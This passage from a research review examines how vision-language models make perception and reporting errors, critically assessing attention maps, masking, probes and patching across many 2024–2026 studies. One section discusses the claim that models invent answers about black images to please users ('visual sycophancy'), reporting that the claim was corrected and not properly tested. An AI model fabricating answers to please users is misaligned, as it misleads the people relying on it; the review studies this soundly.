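The researchers also masked the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary, but they report no control with random patches. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, masking random regions lowered another model's score by 6.1 points. Much of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from hiding nearly a third of the image, regardless of which patches are hidden.

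### Two papers from one study

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result as *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, but does not independently confirm it. Its nine authors include all seven from the other paper. Both papers use the same three models, 3,090 questions and code, and their correlations are identical.

Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. The text of *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports that disabling any one of five important neurons in LLaVA changed accuracy by at most half a point, and a table shows no change for the one neuron it lists. But a figure caption that cites the same table gives an average fall of 30.1%. Two other captions mention 2,500 POPE questions per model, although the sample has 1,000. The papers also report different AUROCs for a probe that predicts PaliGemma's right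 answers on LLaVA-Bench, 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

None of these errors directly affects the attention correlations, but they make the exact figures less trustworthy, and another group should repeat the measurements. The general conclusion has some independent support, since earlier studies found similar attention for right and wrong answers.

### Telling perception errors from reporting errors

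*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) uses attention maps for the third purpose. If a model gives hardly any attention to the relevant region and describes it wrongly, the paper calls the failure "perceptual blindness". If the model attends to the right region but still describes it wrongly, the paper interprets the failure as the model overriding visual evidence it had.

Attention to the right region shows at most that the model located the object. When PaliGemma was asked whether a dog on a surfboard was wearing a collar, its attention was tightly focused on the dog, but it answered "No", although the dog had a red collar. The map would look the same whether the encoder had missed the collar or the language model had failed to use it, so it doesn't show which failure caused the error.

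The map is no better at identifying perception errors. Suppose the image tokens encode a blue banana correctly, but no attention head carries that information to the answer. The banana would be dark on the map, even though this is a reporting error. It could also be dark because the encoder lost the colour, or because the model got the information through other patches.

In a similar example, LLaVA-1.5 was asked to count three baseball players and answered "Four" with 92% confidence, although its attention map had three separate bright areas. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* concludes that the vision encoder had correctly identified three regions. But the map comes from the language model's attention, and three bright areas don't mean that the network had computed the number three.

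An attention map can still help researchers decide what to test. It can suggest which region to cover and which heads to disable, especially after the sinks have been removed. If no head in any layer gives the banana more attention than it gets with an unrelated question, the model may not be reading the banana's tokens. This comparison needs to include attention from the question's words, because in some models much of the visual information passes through them. Even then, a lack of extra attention is only a reason to run a better test.

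### Stronger checks

Three other methods give more direct evidence about influence. They can all be used on the run in which the model wrongly answered "yellow".

| Method | What researchers change | What a lower logit for "blue" would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | The pixels of the banana | The banana was pushing the answer towards "blue" | The encoder receives an unnatural picture |
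| Attention knockout | Attention from chosen positions to the banana's tokens | Those tokens were supplying evidence for "blue" | The information may also take other routes |
| Gradient attribution | Nothing | Not applicable, because it only estimates the effect of small changes | The same region may stand out for any output |

Masking a region measures its total effect on the answer, through every route in the model. It also works on commercial models that provide answer probabilities, and *AnswerMap* applied its strip method to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in this way. But if the same evidence appears twice in the picture, covering only one copy may change nothing. *AnswerMap* cites a finding by Xurui Song and colleagues that, for many inputs, no single attended region was necessary. The effects of a large mask may also come from the unnatural image instead of the missing evidence, so *Evidence Recomposition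 and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) covers only 10% to 30% of the picture.

Masking can also show that a wrong answer depends on the picture. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B wrongly said "yes" to 223 questions about absent objects. When *AnswerMap* covered the region with the highest scores on its map, 69.5% of these false reports changed to "no", compared with 11.2% when it covered a random region. Many of the false reports therefore depended on something specific in the picture, not only on a general tendency to say "yes". Masking doesn't show whether the model mistook one object for another or, for example, expected a chair because there was a dining table.

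**Attention knockout** leaves the picture and the encoder alone. Researchers set chosen attention scores so low that the corresponding weights become zero. If the blocked patches had a total weight of b, each remaining weight a becomes

a′ = a / (1 − b)

With b = 0.2, the other weights grow by a quarter, so part of the effect may come from that increase. Blocking random patches with about the same total weight would help control for this.

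A knockout can show which tokens caused an error. For example, blocking the "peacock" tokens made Gemma-4 31B better at counting legs, so the information it needed was evidently available without them. But if blocking the banana's tokens has no effect, the colour may be missing from those tokens, or the model may be getting it from neighbouring patches.

**Gradient attribution** needs only one run of the model and a backward pass, which calculates how much the margin m would change if each image token's state h_j changed slightly:

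g_j = ∂m / ∂h_j

The length of the gradient g_j gives the brightness of the patch. Unlike attention weights, the gradient takes account of later layers. In the *AnswerMap* test, combining gradients with attention found influential cells about twice as often as attention alone on TextVQA, though less often than occlusion. However, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If the model is already very confident, the gradient can be close to zero even where covering the whole object would change the answer.

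In *InCue*, Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) tested an existing method that uses gradients of the model's uncertainty to decide which part of a picture to enlarge. They replaced the uncertainty with a random combination of the output logits, which has nothing to do with the answer, and the method selected regions just as well. The gradients apparently found prominent or relevant areas regardless of what the model was uncertain about. Anyone who uses a gradient map to explain the answer "yellow" should therefore compare it with a map for a random output.

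### Copying the evidence

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the image tokens already contained enough information. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a second copy of the tokens covering the relevant region, which people had marked with boxes. The encoder did not process the picture again, so the copies contained no new visual detail. Accuracy rose by 12.1%, compared with 2.3% when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole picture. Increasing the model's attention to the original tokens had a similar effect.

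When adding the copies corrected an answer, the original tokens must already have contained enough information to get it right. Many of the original mistakes were therefore reporting errors, although the copies also gave the model a cue about where to look. The experiment is less informative about the questions that stayed wrong, because their tokens may have lost the necessary detail or the model may have been unable to use it.

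The same researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on V-Star with two enlarged crops, one from the original high-resolution picture and one from the smaller version the model had already received. Both improved accuracy considerably, and the high-resolution crop was only 0.5% better. So when a crop corrects an answer, that doesn't show that the model had been missing detail. Such tests also need a random crop for comparison. In *AnswerMap*, among 42 questions that Qwen3-VL-4B had answered wrongly, adding a crop of the region its map highlighted corrected 50%, and adding a random crop corrected 38%.

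## How do errors divide between perception, reporting and what lies between?

Many of the errors examined so far were reporting errors, but the researchers mostly used clear pictures and simple questions. Small or distant objects cause more perception errors, and harder questions cause errors that fit neither category well.

### Pictures the encoder barely separates

In 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues collected pairs of pictures that look different to people but get nearly the same features from CLIP, the encoder in many models of the time. Leading models did badly on the resulting test, MMVP. If a dog facing left and a dog facing right have nearly the same features, the language model has little information to tell them apart, although two vectors can be very similar overall and still differ along one direction that later layers could use.

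Theodoridis and colleagues tested newer encoders with their rendered traffic scenes. They used six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, two of them versions of the same model, and placed objects 5 to 50 metres from the camera. Because some tasks had two possible answers and others five, they corrected the probes' accuracy for guessing:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

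Probes on the encoder detected the presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel almost perfectly up to 20 metres and less well from 30 metres on. A pedestrian 30 metres away still measured 49 by 92 pixels in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. At short range, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL had clear information about which way a bicycle faced, but from 20 metres on the corrected accuracy was close to zero.

None of the six models uses CLIP, so the study can't show how much newer encoders have improved. Ovis2.5's encoder did best throughout, which suggests the choice of encoder still matters. Three of the models had received extra training on spatial tasks or driving, but it made little difference.

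The result also depended on how the researchers built the probe. One task was to tell which of a truck's two blinkers was on. When they averaged the encoder's vectors over the whole picture, the probes found almost nothing. When they averaged the vectors separately over the left and right sides, the corrected accuracy at 5 metres was about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL.

Theodoridis and colleagues count a failure as perceptual, not cognitive, if a linear probe can't find the information at the last layer, so they draw the line later in the network than this report does. At 5 and 10 metres, Ovis2.5's encoder contained good evidence of which way an object faced, but probes in its language model did poorly. Theodoridis and colleagues would call a resulting wrong answer a perceptual failure, while this report calls it a reporting error because the encoder contained the visual information,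 even though the model may never have computed "left" or "right".

### Why a plainly blue banana reveals few perception errors

Tests of conflicts with expectation contain few pictures like these. A recoloured banana is normally the subject of the photograph, and its colour covers many patches, so it stays visible after shrinking that would erase a distant blinker. Test builders also want edits that a person notices at once, because a wrong answer about a subtle edit would be weak evidence about expectations. They choose objects with a strong usual colour or number of parts, where overrides are most likely.

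The mix of errors changes when image quality drops. Veikherman and colleagues estimated that most of two models' errors on ordinary photographs involved evidence the models had but didn't use. They also tested the effect of adding noise to the object in question. Without noise, their probes found evidence for the right answer in 86.5% of LLaVA-1.6's original errors. With the strongest noise, they found it in 10.4% of the same cases, and the model's overall error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. Heavy noise may also have made the probes less reliable, but much of the evidence must have been lost. A share measured on clear photographs is therefore a poor guide to errors on blurred or distant objects.

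### Shapes and faces without a name

A model can also have good information about something it has no word for. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures, marked one item in the first and asked which of four marked candidates in the second matched it. Some items had ordinary names, such as a bicycle pedal, a star or a celebrity's face. Others had none, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame, a random squiggle or a computer-generated face.

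For comparison, the researchers used an untrained readout like that of Fu and colleagues, which picks the candidate with the most similar hidden states. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B in per cent; guessing would score 25. The last column gives a probe's minimum accuracy on the model's errors, calculated with the formula from the better of the two kinds of answer.

| Items to match | Direct answer | Answer after written reasoning | Best readout | Readout on the model's errors, at least |
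|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts of objects | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 10 |
| Unnamed parts of objects | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 26 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 | 51 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 | 24 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 | 68 |

For squiggles, this is strong evidence that the model had the information it needed. For unnamed parts and unknown faces, the minimum is about what guessing would give, so the totals don't show that most of those errors were reporting errors. The readout also did worse on unnamed items than on named ones, so part of the difference between them may be visual.

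Written reasoning seems to work by turning the comparison into words. It helped Qwen3-VL-8B more with named parts than with unnamed ones, and it made the squiggle results much worse. Shahgir and colleagues found that when the models had no name to use, they often invented misleading descriptions. The logit lens showed a related difference in Gemma-3-12B, where an image token on a star decoded to "triangle" and "pointed" before "star", while the words for different squiggles overlapped more.

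To test whether names matter, they taught two small models an arbitrary name for each squiggle. The training tasks never asked the models to compare shapes between two pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B's matching score rose from 29.0% to 86.0% with names of everyday objects, such as "feather", and to 62.8% with random strings. Gemma-3-4B gained most from random strings, rising from 30.5% to 65.1%. Qwen's 86.0% was higher than the readout's original 74.2%, so the training may have improved the visual information too, or the readout may have missed some of it.

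A model can learn to match shapes without naming them, however. After training on 1,000 matching problems with squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.0% on simple mazes, which it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell to about 62% on the most complex squiggles and mazes. The model could learn to compare shapes directly, but its earlier training had apparently not taught it to. Its mistakes before the squiggle training count as reporting errors where the readout succeeds, but it probably had no finished comparison to report.

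### Recognising someone without recalling the fact

To answer "Where is this actor from?" about a picture, a model has to recognise the actor and then recall a fact about them. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared questions about an entity in a picture with questions that described the entity in text. Accuracy was lower with the picture, by as much as 18% in some models. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect, with recall falling by half when models had to rely on the picture.

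*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that 11 of 14 vision-language models recalled facts less well than the text models they were built on. Patching and probing in five of the 14 suggested that the weaker models identified the entity too late in the network to use the layers that recall facts, while the better ones identified it early enough. Cohen and colleagues also found that useful information left the image tokens only in much deeper layers, leaving few layers in which to recall facts.

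These mistakes fit the definition of a reporting error, since the model has identified the actor correctly. But the missing fact is the actor's birthplace, which isn't in the picture.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted such failures with follow-up questions. They asked whether the picture showed the true entity, and whether it showed each of three others of the same kind. They counted the entity as recognised if the model answered "yes" for the true one and "no" for the other three. If a model recognised the entity but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the entity's name in it. They used photographs of famous people, places, logos and paintings from PopVQA, and of plants and animals from iNaturalist. These are the ranges across four models, in per cent of all questions.

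| Outcome | Recognised the entity? | Right once the question gave the name? | PopVQA | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | No | Not applicable | 9.2–22.7 | 6.4–26.4 |
| Unknown fact | Yes | No | 36.8–37.7 | 50.7–63.8 |
| Unrecallable fact | Yes | Yes | 14.4–21.0 | 13.0–21.3 |

By this test, about 28% to 36% of the errors that came after recognition on PopVQA were failures of recall. In the rest, the model apparently didn't know the fact. The proportions also depend on the choice of questions, because the researchers removed every question that any of the models could answer from a blank white picture.

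The recognition test used by Vo and colleagues is fairly easy, and they acknowledge that a model may pass it with only a coarse idea of the entity. For example, a model that can tell a moth from a beetle may reject the wrong names without being able to identify the moth. In that case, adding the name to the question supplies visual knowledge the model lacked, and the supposed failure of recall began in perception.

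*Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (2026) reports that failure to recognise the entity accounted for 76.3% of wrong answers in four models that write out their reasoning before answering. In the study by Vo and colleagues, unknown entities made up at most about 35% of the errors. The studies used different models and questions, but two other reasons for the gap seem likely. A reasoning model has to produce the entity's name itself, which is harder than confirming it. Once it has written the name, it can also recall the fact from text, which should remove much of the timing problem and leave recognition as the main obstacle.

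A network that fails to recognise someone may still have the visual information. It could represent a face in detail without having learned whose it is, as with the dog breeds.

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each outcome before the model answered. The probes barely separated unknown facts from unrecallable ones, scoring 53.5 against 49.8 for random guessing. They did much better, 97.0 against 31.4, at separating unknown entities from entities that a model no longer recognised after the researchers degraded the picture. But only the second group contained degraded pictures, so a probe could succeed by detecting blur or noise.

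### Reading every fact and choosing wrongly

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* tests models on questions that depend on several facts at once. Each problem shows a grid of cards, and each card lists its cost, weight, colour, type and compatible cards. When the grid has eight cards, the model has to choose three that stay within budget, include a required colour, respect limits on types and are all compatible. Exactly one choice is valid, so a random choice of three has a 1 in 56 chance of being right.

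Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when it saw them one at a time, but only 19.75% of its choices from eight cards were valid. When it got the same facts as text, 33.50% were valid. Having to read the picture therefore explains some of the failures, but most remained when the model got the facts as text.

A single card is easier to read than a full grid, so the researchers also asked four smaller models about each card while showing them the whole grid. They then looked only at grids where a model had answered every question correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did this for 362 of 400 eight-card grids and chose a valid set in 5.8% of those grids. InternVL3-8B did it for 389 and chose a valid set in 13.4%. Gemma-3-27B was not among the four. The control also can't show that a model had every fact available while choosing a set, because answering about one card is a different computation.

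Other versions of the task show where the difficulty lies. These are results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with eight cards.

| Task | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Find the right three cards from their descriptions | 97.50 |
| Choose three that meet only the colour and type conditions | 95.25 |
| Choose three that stay within only the cost and weight limits | 49.50 |
| Choose three that are compatible | 29.75 |
| Choose three that meet all the conditions | 13.25 |

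The model could find cards in the grid and return their labels. It had trouble adding up costs and checking compatibility, and more trouble doing all of these at once. Some of the differences arise because tasks with fewer conditions have more valid choices. A second task, finding the cheapest route through a network, gave a similar result. Four models read every link correctly in isolation, but with 16 links shown, they found the right route only 13% to 43% of the time.

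On eight-card grids, probes for whether a card belonged to the solution had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 across four models, compared with 0.52 to 0.61 for probes for whether the model would answer correctly. A cheap card of the required colour is more likely to be in the solution, so a probe could do fairly well on the first task from facts about single cards. The higher scores therefore don't show that the networks had solved the problem.

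For the state-replacement test, they made one wrong card tempting by giving it a low cost and the required colour, but left it incompatible with the others. They kept the four-card problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved before this change and failed after it, then copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one at every prompt position. This corrected 96% of the failures when done at the first layer, 88% about two thirds of the way through the network, and only 3% about three quarters of the way through. States from an unrelated problem corrected almost none at any of these depths.

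Early in the network, this patch amounts to giving the model the easier grid, so it can't show that the failed run contained the right choice. It does suggest that the model finishes using the cards' information about three quarters of the way through its layers. Patching only the image tokens worked best in early layers, and patching only the text positions began to help later, as expected if information moves from the cards to the text.

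A combination error is hard to classify as either a perception error or a reporting error. The facts may all be in the image tokens, but the valid set isn't a visual fact the model could read off. The paper also reports that when models only extracted the facts and a program did the choosing, the combined system could solve difficult problems. Many of these failures therefore seem to come from reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones that reason at length may do much better.

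### Sorting responses to a black picture

Hong and Quan tried to sort individual responses by cause. They gave nine models 1,000 questions each, once with the real picture and once with a black one, and calculated three scores. The first is an anomaly score. It measures how much the black picture raises the probability of sentences such as "The image is completely black":

anomaly = max over sentences a of [ S(a | black) − S(a | real) ]

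S is the average log-probability per token. The second score measures how much the picture affects the probabilities of the model's next words:

dependence = D_KL( P(next word | real) ‖ P(next word | black) )

D_KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and Hong and Quan average it over the 30% of words where it is largest. The third score compares the model's own response to the black picture with the most probable of the sentences that admit something is wrong:

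competition = S(response | black) − S(best such sentence | black)

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, interpreted a positive competition score as a sign that the model had made something up to please the user. On that basis, it classified 69.6% of responses as "visual sycophancy" and found no case in which a model properly declined to answer.

That rule was wrong, as Hong and Quan explain in a corrected version. A model's own response is almost always more probable than a fixed sentence, even when the response is "The image you provided is completely black". The score was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 responses that reached this stage, and 4,299 of those were refusals. They now use a language model to judge whether each response commits to an answer, and they have withdrawn their claims that sycophancy dominates and that refusals have disappeared.

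| Mode | Anomaly score above 1.5? | Dependence score above 1.0? | Response to the black picture | Share of responses, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | No | Not used | Not used | 5.6 |
| Language shortcut | Yes | No | Not used | 18.6 |
| Visual sycophancy | Yes | Yes | Gives an answer | 28.1 |
| Robust refusal | Yes | Yes | Declines | 47.8 |

The averages hide large differences between models. This table lists Hong and Quan's results in per cent, from most refusals to fewest, with the share of sycophancy under both rules.

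| Model | Refusal | Sycophancy, old rule | Sycophancy, corrected | Shortcut | Blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.0 | 98.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.7 | 96.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66.0 | 70.3 | 4.3 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 55.2 | 95.3 | 40.1 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9 | 72.4 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 44.5 | 78.8 | 34.3 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
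| Phi-3.5-Vision | 18.4 | 58.5 | 40.2 | 39.8 | 1.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.1 | 79.9 | 71.8 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.1 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 25.2 | 42.8 |

These are not shares of errors on real pictures. The three scores hardly predict whether a model answers correctly when it can see the picture, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56. Qwen3-VL-32B almost always declines to answer questions about a black picture, but it could still call a blue banana yellow.

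"Perceptual blindness" is also a doubtful name, because the anomaly score comes from output probabilities. A low score may mean only that the model is unlikely to say that a picture is black. In Pixtral-12B, probes separated black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy, yet 5.3% of the model's responses fell into the "perceptual blindness" category.

### Did the models want to please?

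The experiment doesn't support the idea that models make up answers to please the user, because Hong and Quan never varied what the user hoped or expected to hear. A model that had learned to answer every question would respond the same way. Hong and Quan also acknowledge that a model can reasonably answer some questions without a picture, and their method counts those answers as committing too.

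One of their training experiments fits the simpler explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its responses to real pictures over its responses to black ones. It then made up answers for 99.7% of black pictures, up from 45.8%, while its accuracy on real pictures fell by one point. Training can evidently change how readily a model answers without much changing how well it reads pictures. To test for sycophancy, researchers could keep the picture fixed, tell the model which answer the user hopes for, and see whether its response shifts toward that answer.

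### How far the thresholds and the test set move the shares

The cut-off for dependence has the largest effect. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the share of language shortcuts from 18.6% to 7.0%, and raising it to 2.0 increases the share to 47.7%. As the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 2.0, sycophancy falls from 35.8% to 14.7%. Hong and Quan set the cut-off near the 25th percentile of the scores, so about a quarter of the responses had to fall below it. The overall share of shortcuts therefore partly reflects that choice, although differences between models are still informative.

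Moving the anomaly cut-off from 0.5 to 2.5 raises blindness from 0.1% to 20.7%. Refusals stay at 46% to 48%, probably because a model that generates sentences calling the picture black also assigns them a high probability.

Replacing the black picture with random noise greatly changes the results for individual models. Pixtral-12B's share of sycophancy falls from 71.8% to 33.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rises from 25.5% to 46.2%. A model's category therefore depends on whether the picture is black or noise.

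The division also depends on the questions. On 200 questions from HallusionBench, a test that includes charts and tables, Pixtral-12B's share of blindness doubled to 10.5%, and the share of its responses that passed both cut-offs fell from 79.9% to 66.5%. Hong and Quan brought the share that passed back up to 79.0% by moving the cut-offs to the same percentiles as before. But matching percentiles almost guarantees similar shares, so this doesn't show that the model behaved similarly on the two tests.

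### Sorting errors by what the middle layers favour

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) used the logit lens at the answer position to sort models' actual errors into three types. An error was a prior override if the model gave the answer it generally favours, such as "yes". Other errors were "encoded but disconnected" if the right answer had led at any of the chosen middle layers, and perception failures if it had not. On POPE, the right answer had led at one or more of these layers in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's and 68.5% of InternVL3's.

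These high figures probably come from a default "yes" in the middle layers. When a model wrongly answered "no", "yes" had led earlier in 95% to 100% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", "no" had led earlier in fewer than 5%. Middle layers that favoured "yes" for every picture would produce this result even if they carried no information about whether the object was there. One could check this by counting how often "yes" leads in those layers when the object is absent and the model correctly answers "no".

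The corrections have the same weakness, since a general push towards "yes" would also produce them. Adding the middle-layer prediction to LLaVA's final logits corrected 86% of the "disconnected" errors, all of which were wrong "no" answers, and none of the wrong "yes" answers.

Zhang also patched hidden states from questions the model had answered correctly into the failed runs. This corrected no errors in LLaVA or Qwen and at most 1 in 50 in InternVL3, and Zhang concludes that the middle-layer signal doesn't affect the answer. But the correct answer to each donor question was the opposite of the correct answer in the failed run. If the model had wrongly answered "no", the donor states came from a run where it had correctly answered "no". The patch should therefore have left the error in place even if the copied states fully determined the answer.

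On MMVP, the test built from pictures that CLIP barely tells apart, the right answer led at a middle layer in only 29.5% of LLaVA-1.5's errors. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP, so more of these errors than of those on POPE may well have begun in perception. But comparing the two tests can't show how many, because a default "yes" may match the right answer less often on MMVP.
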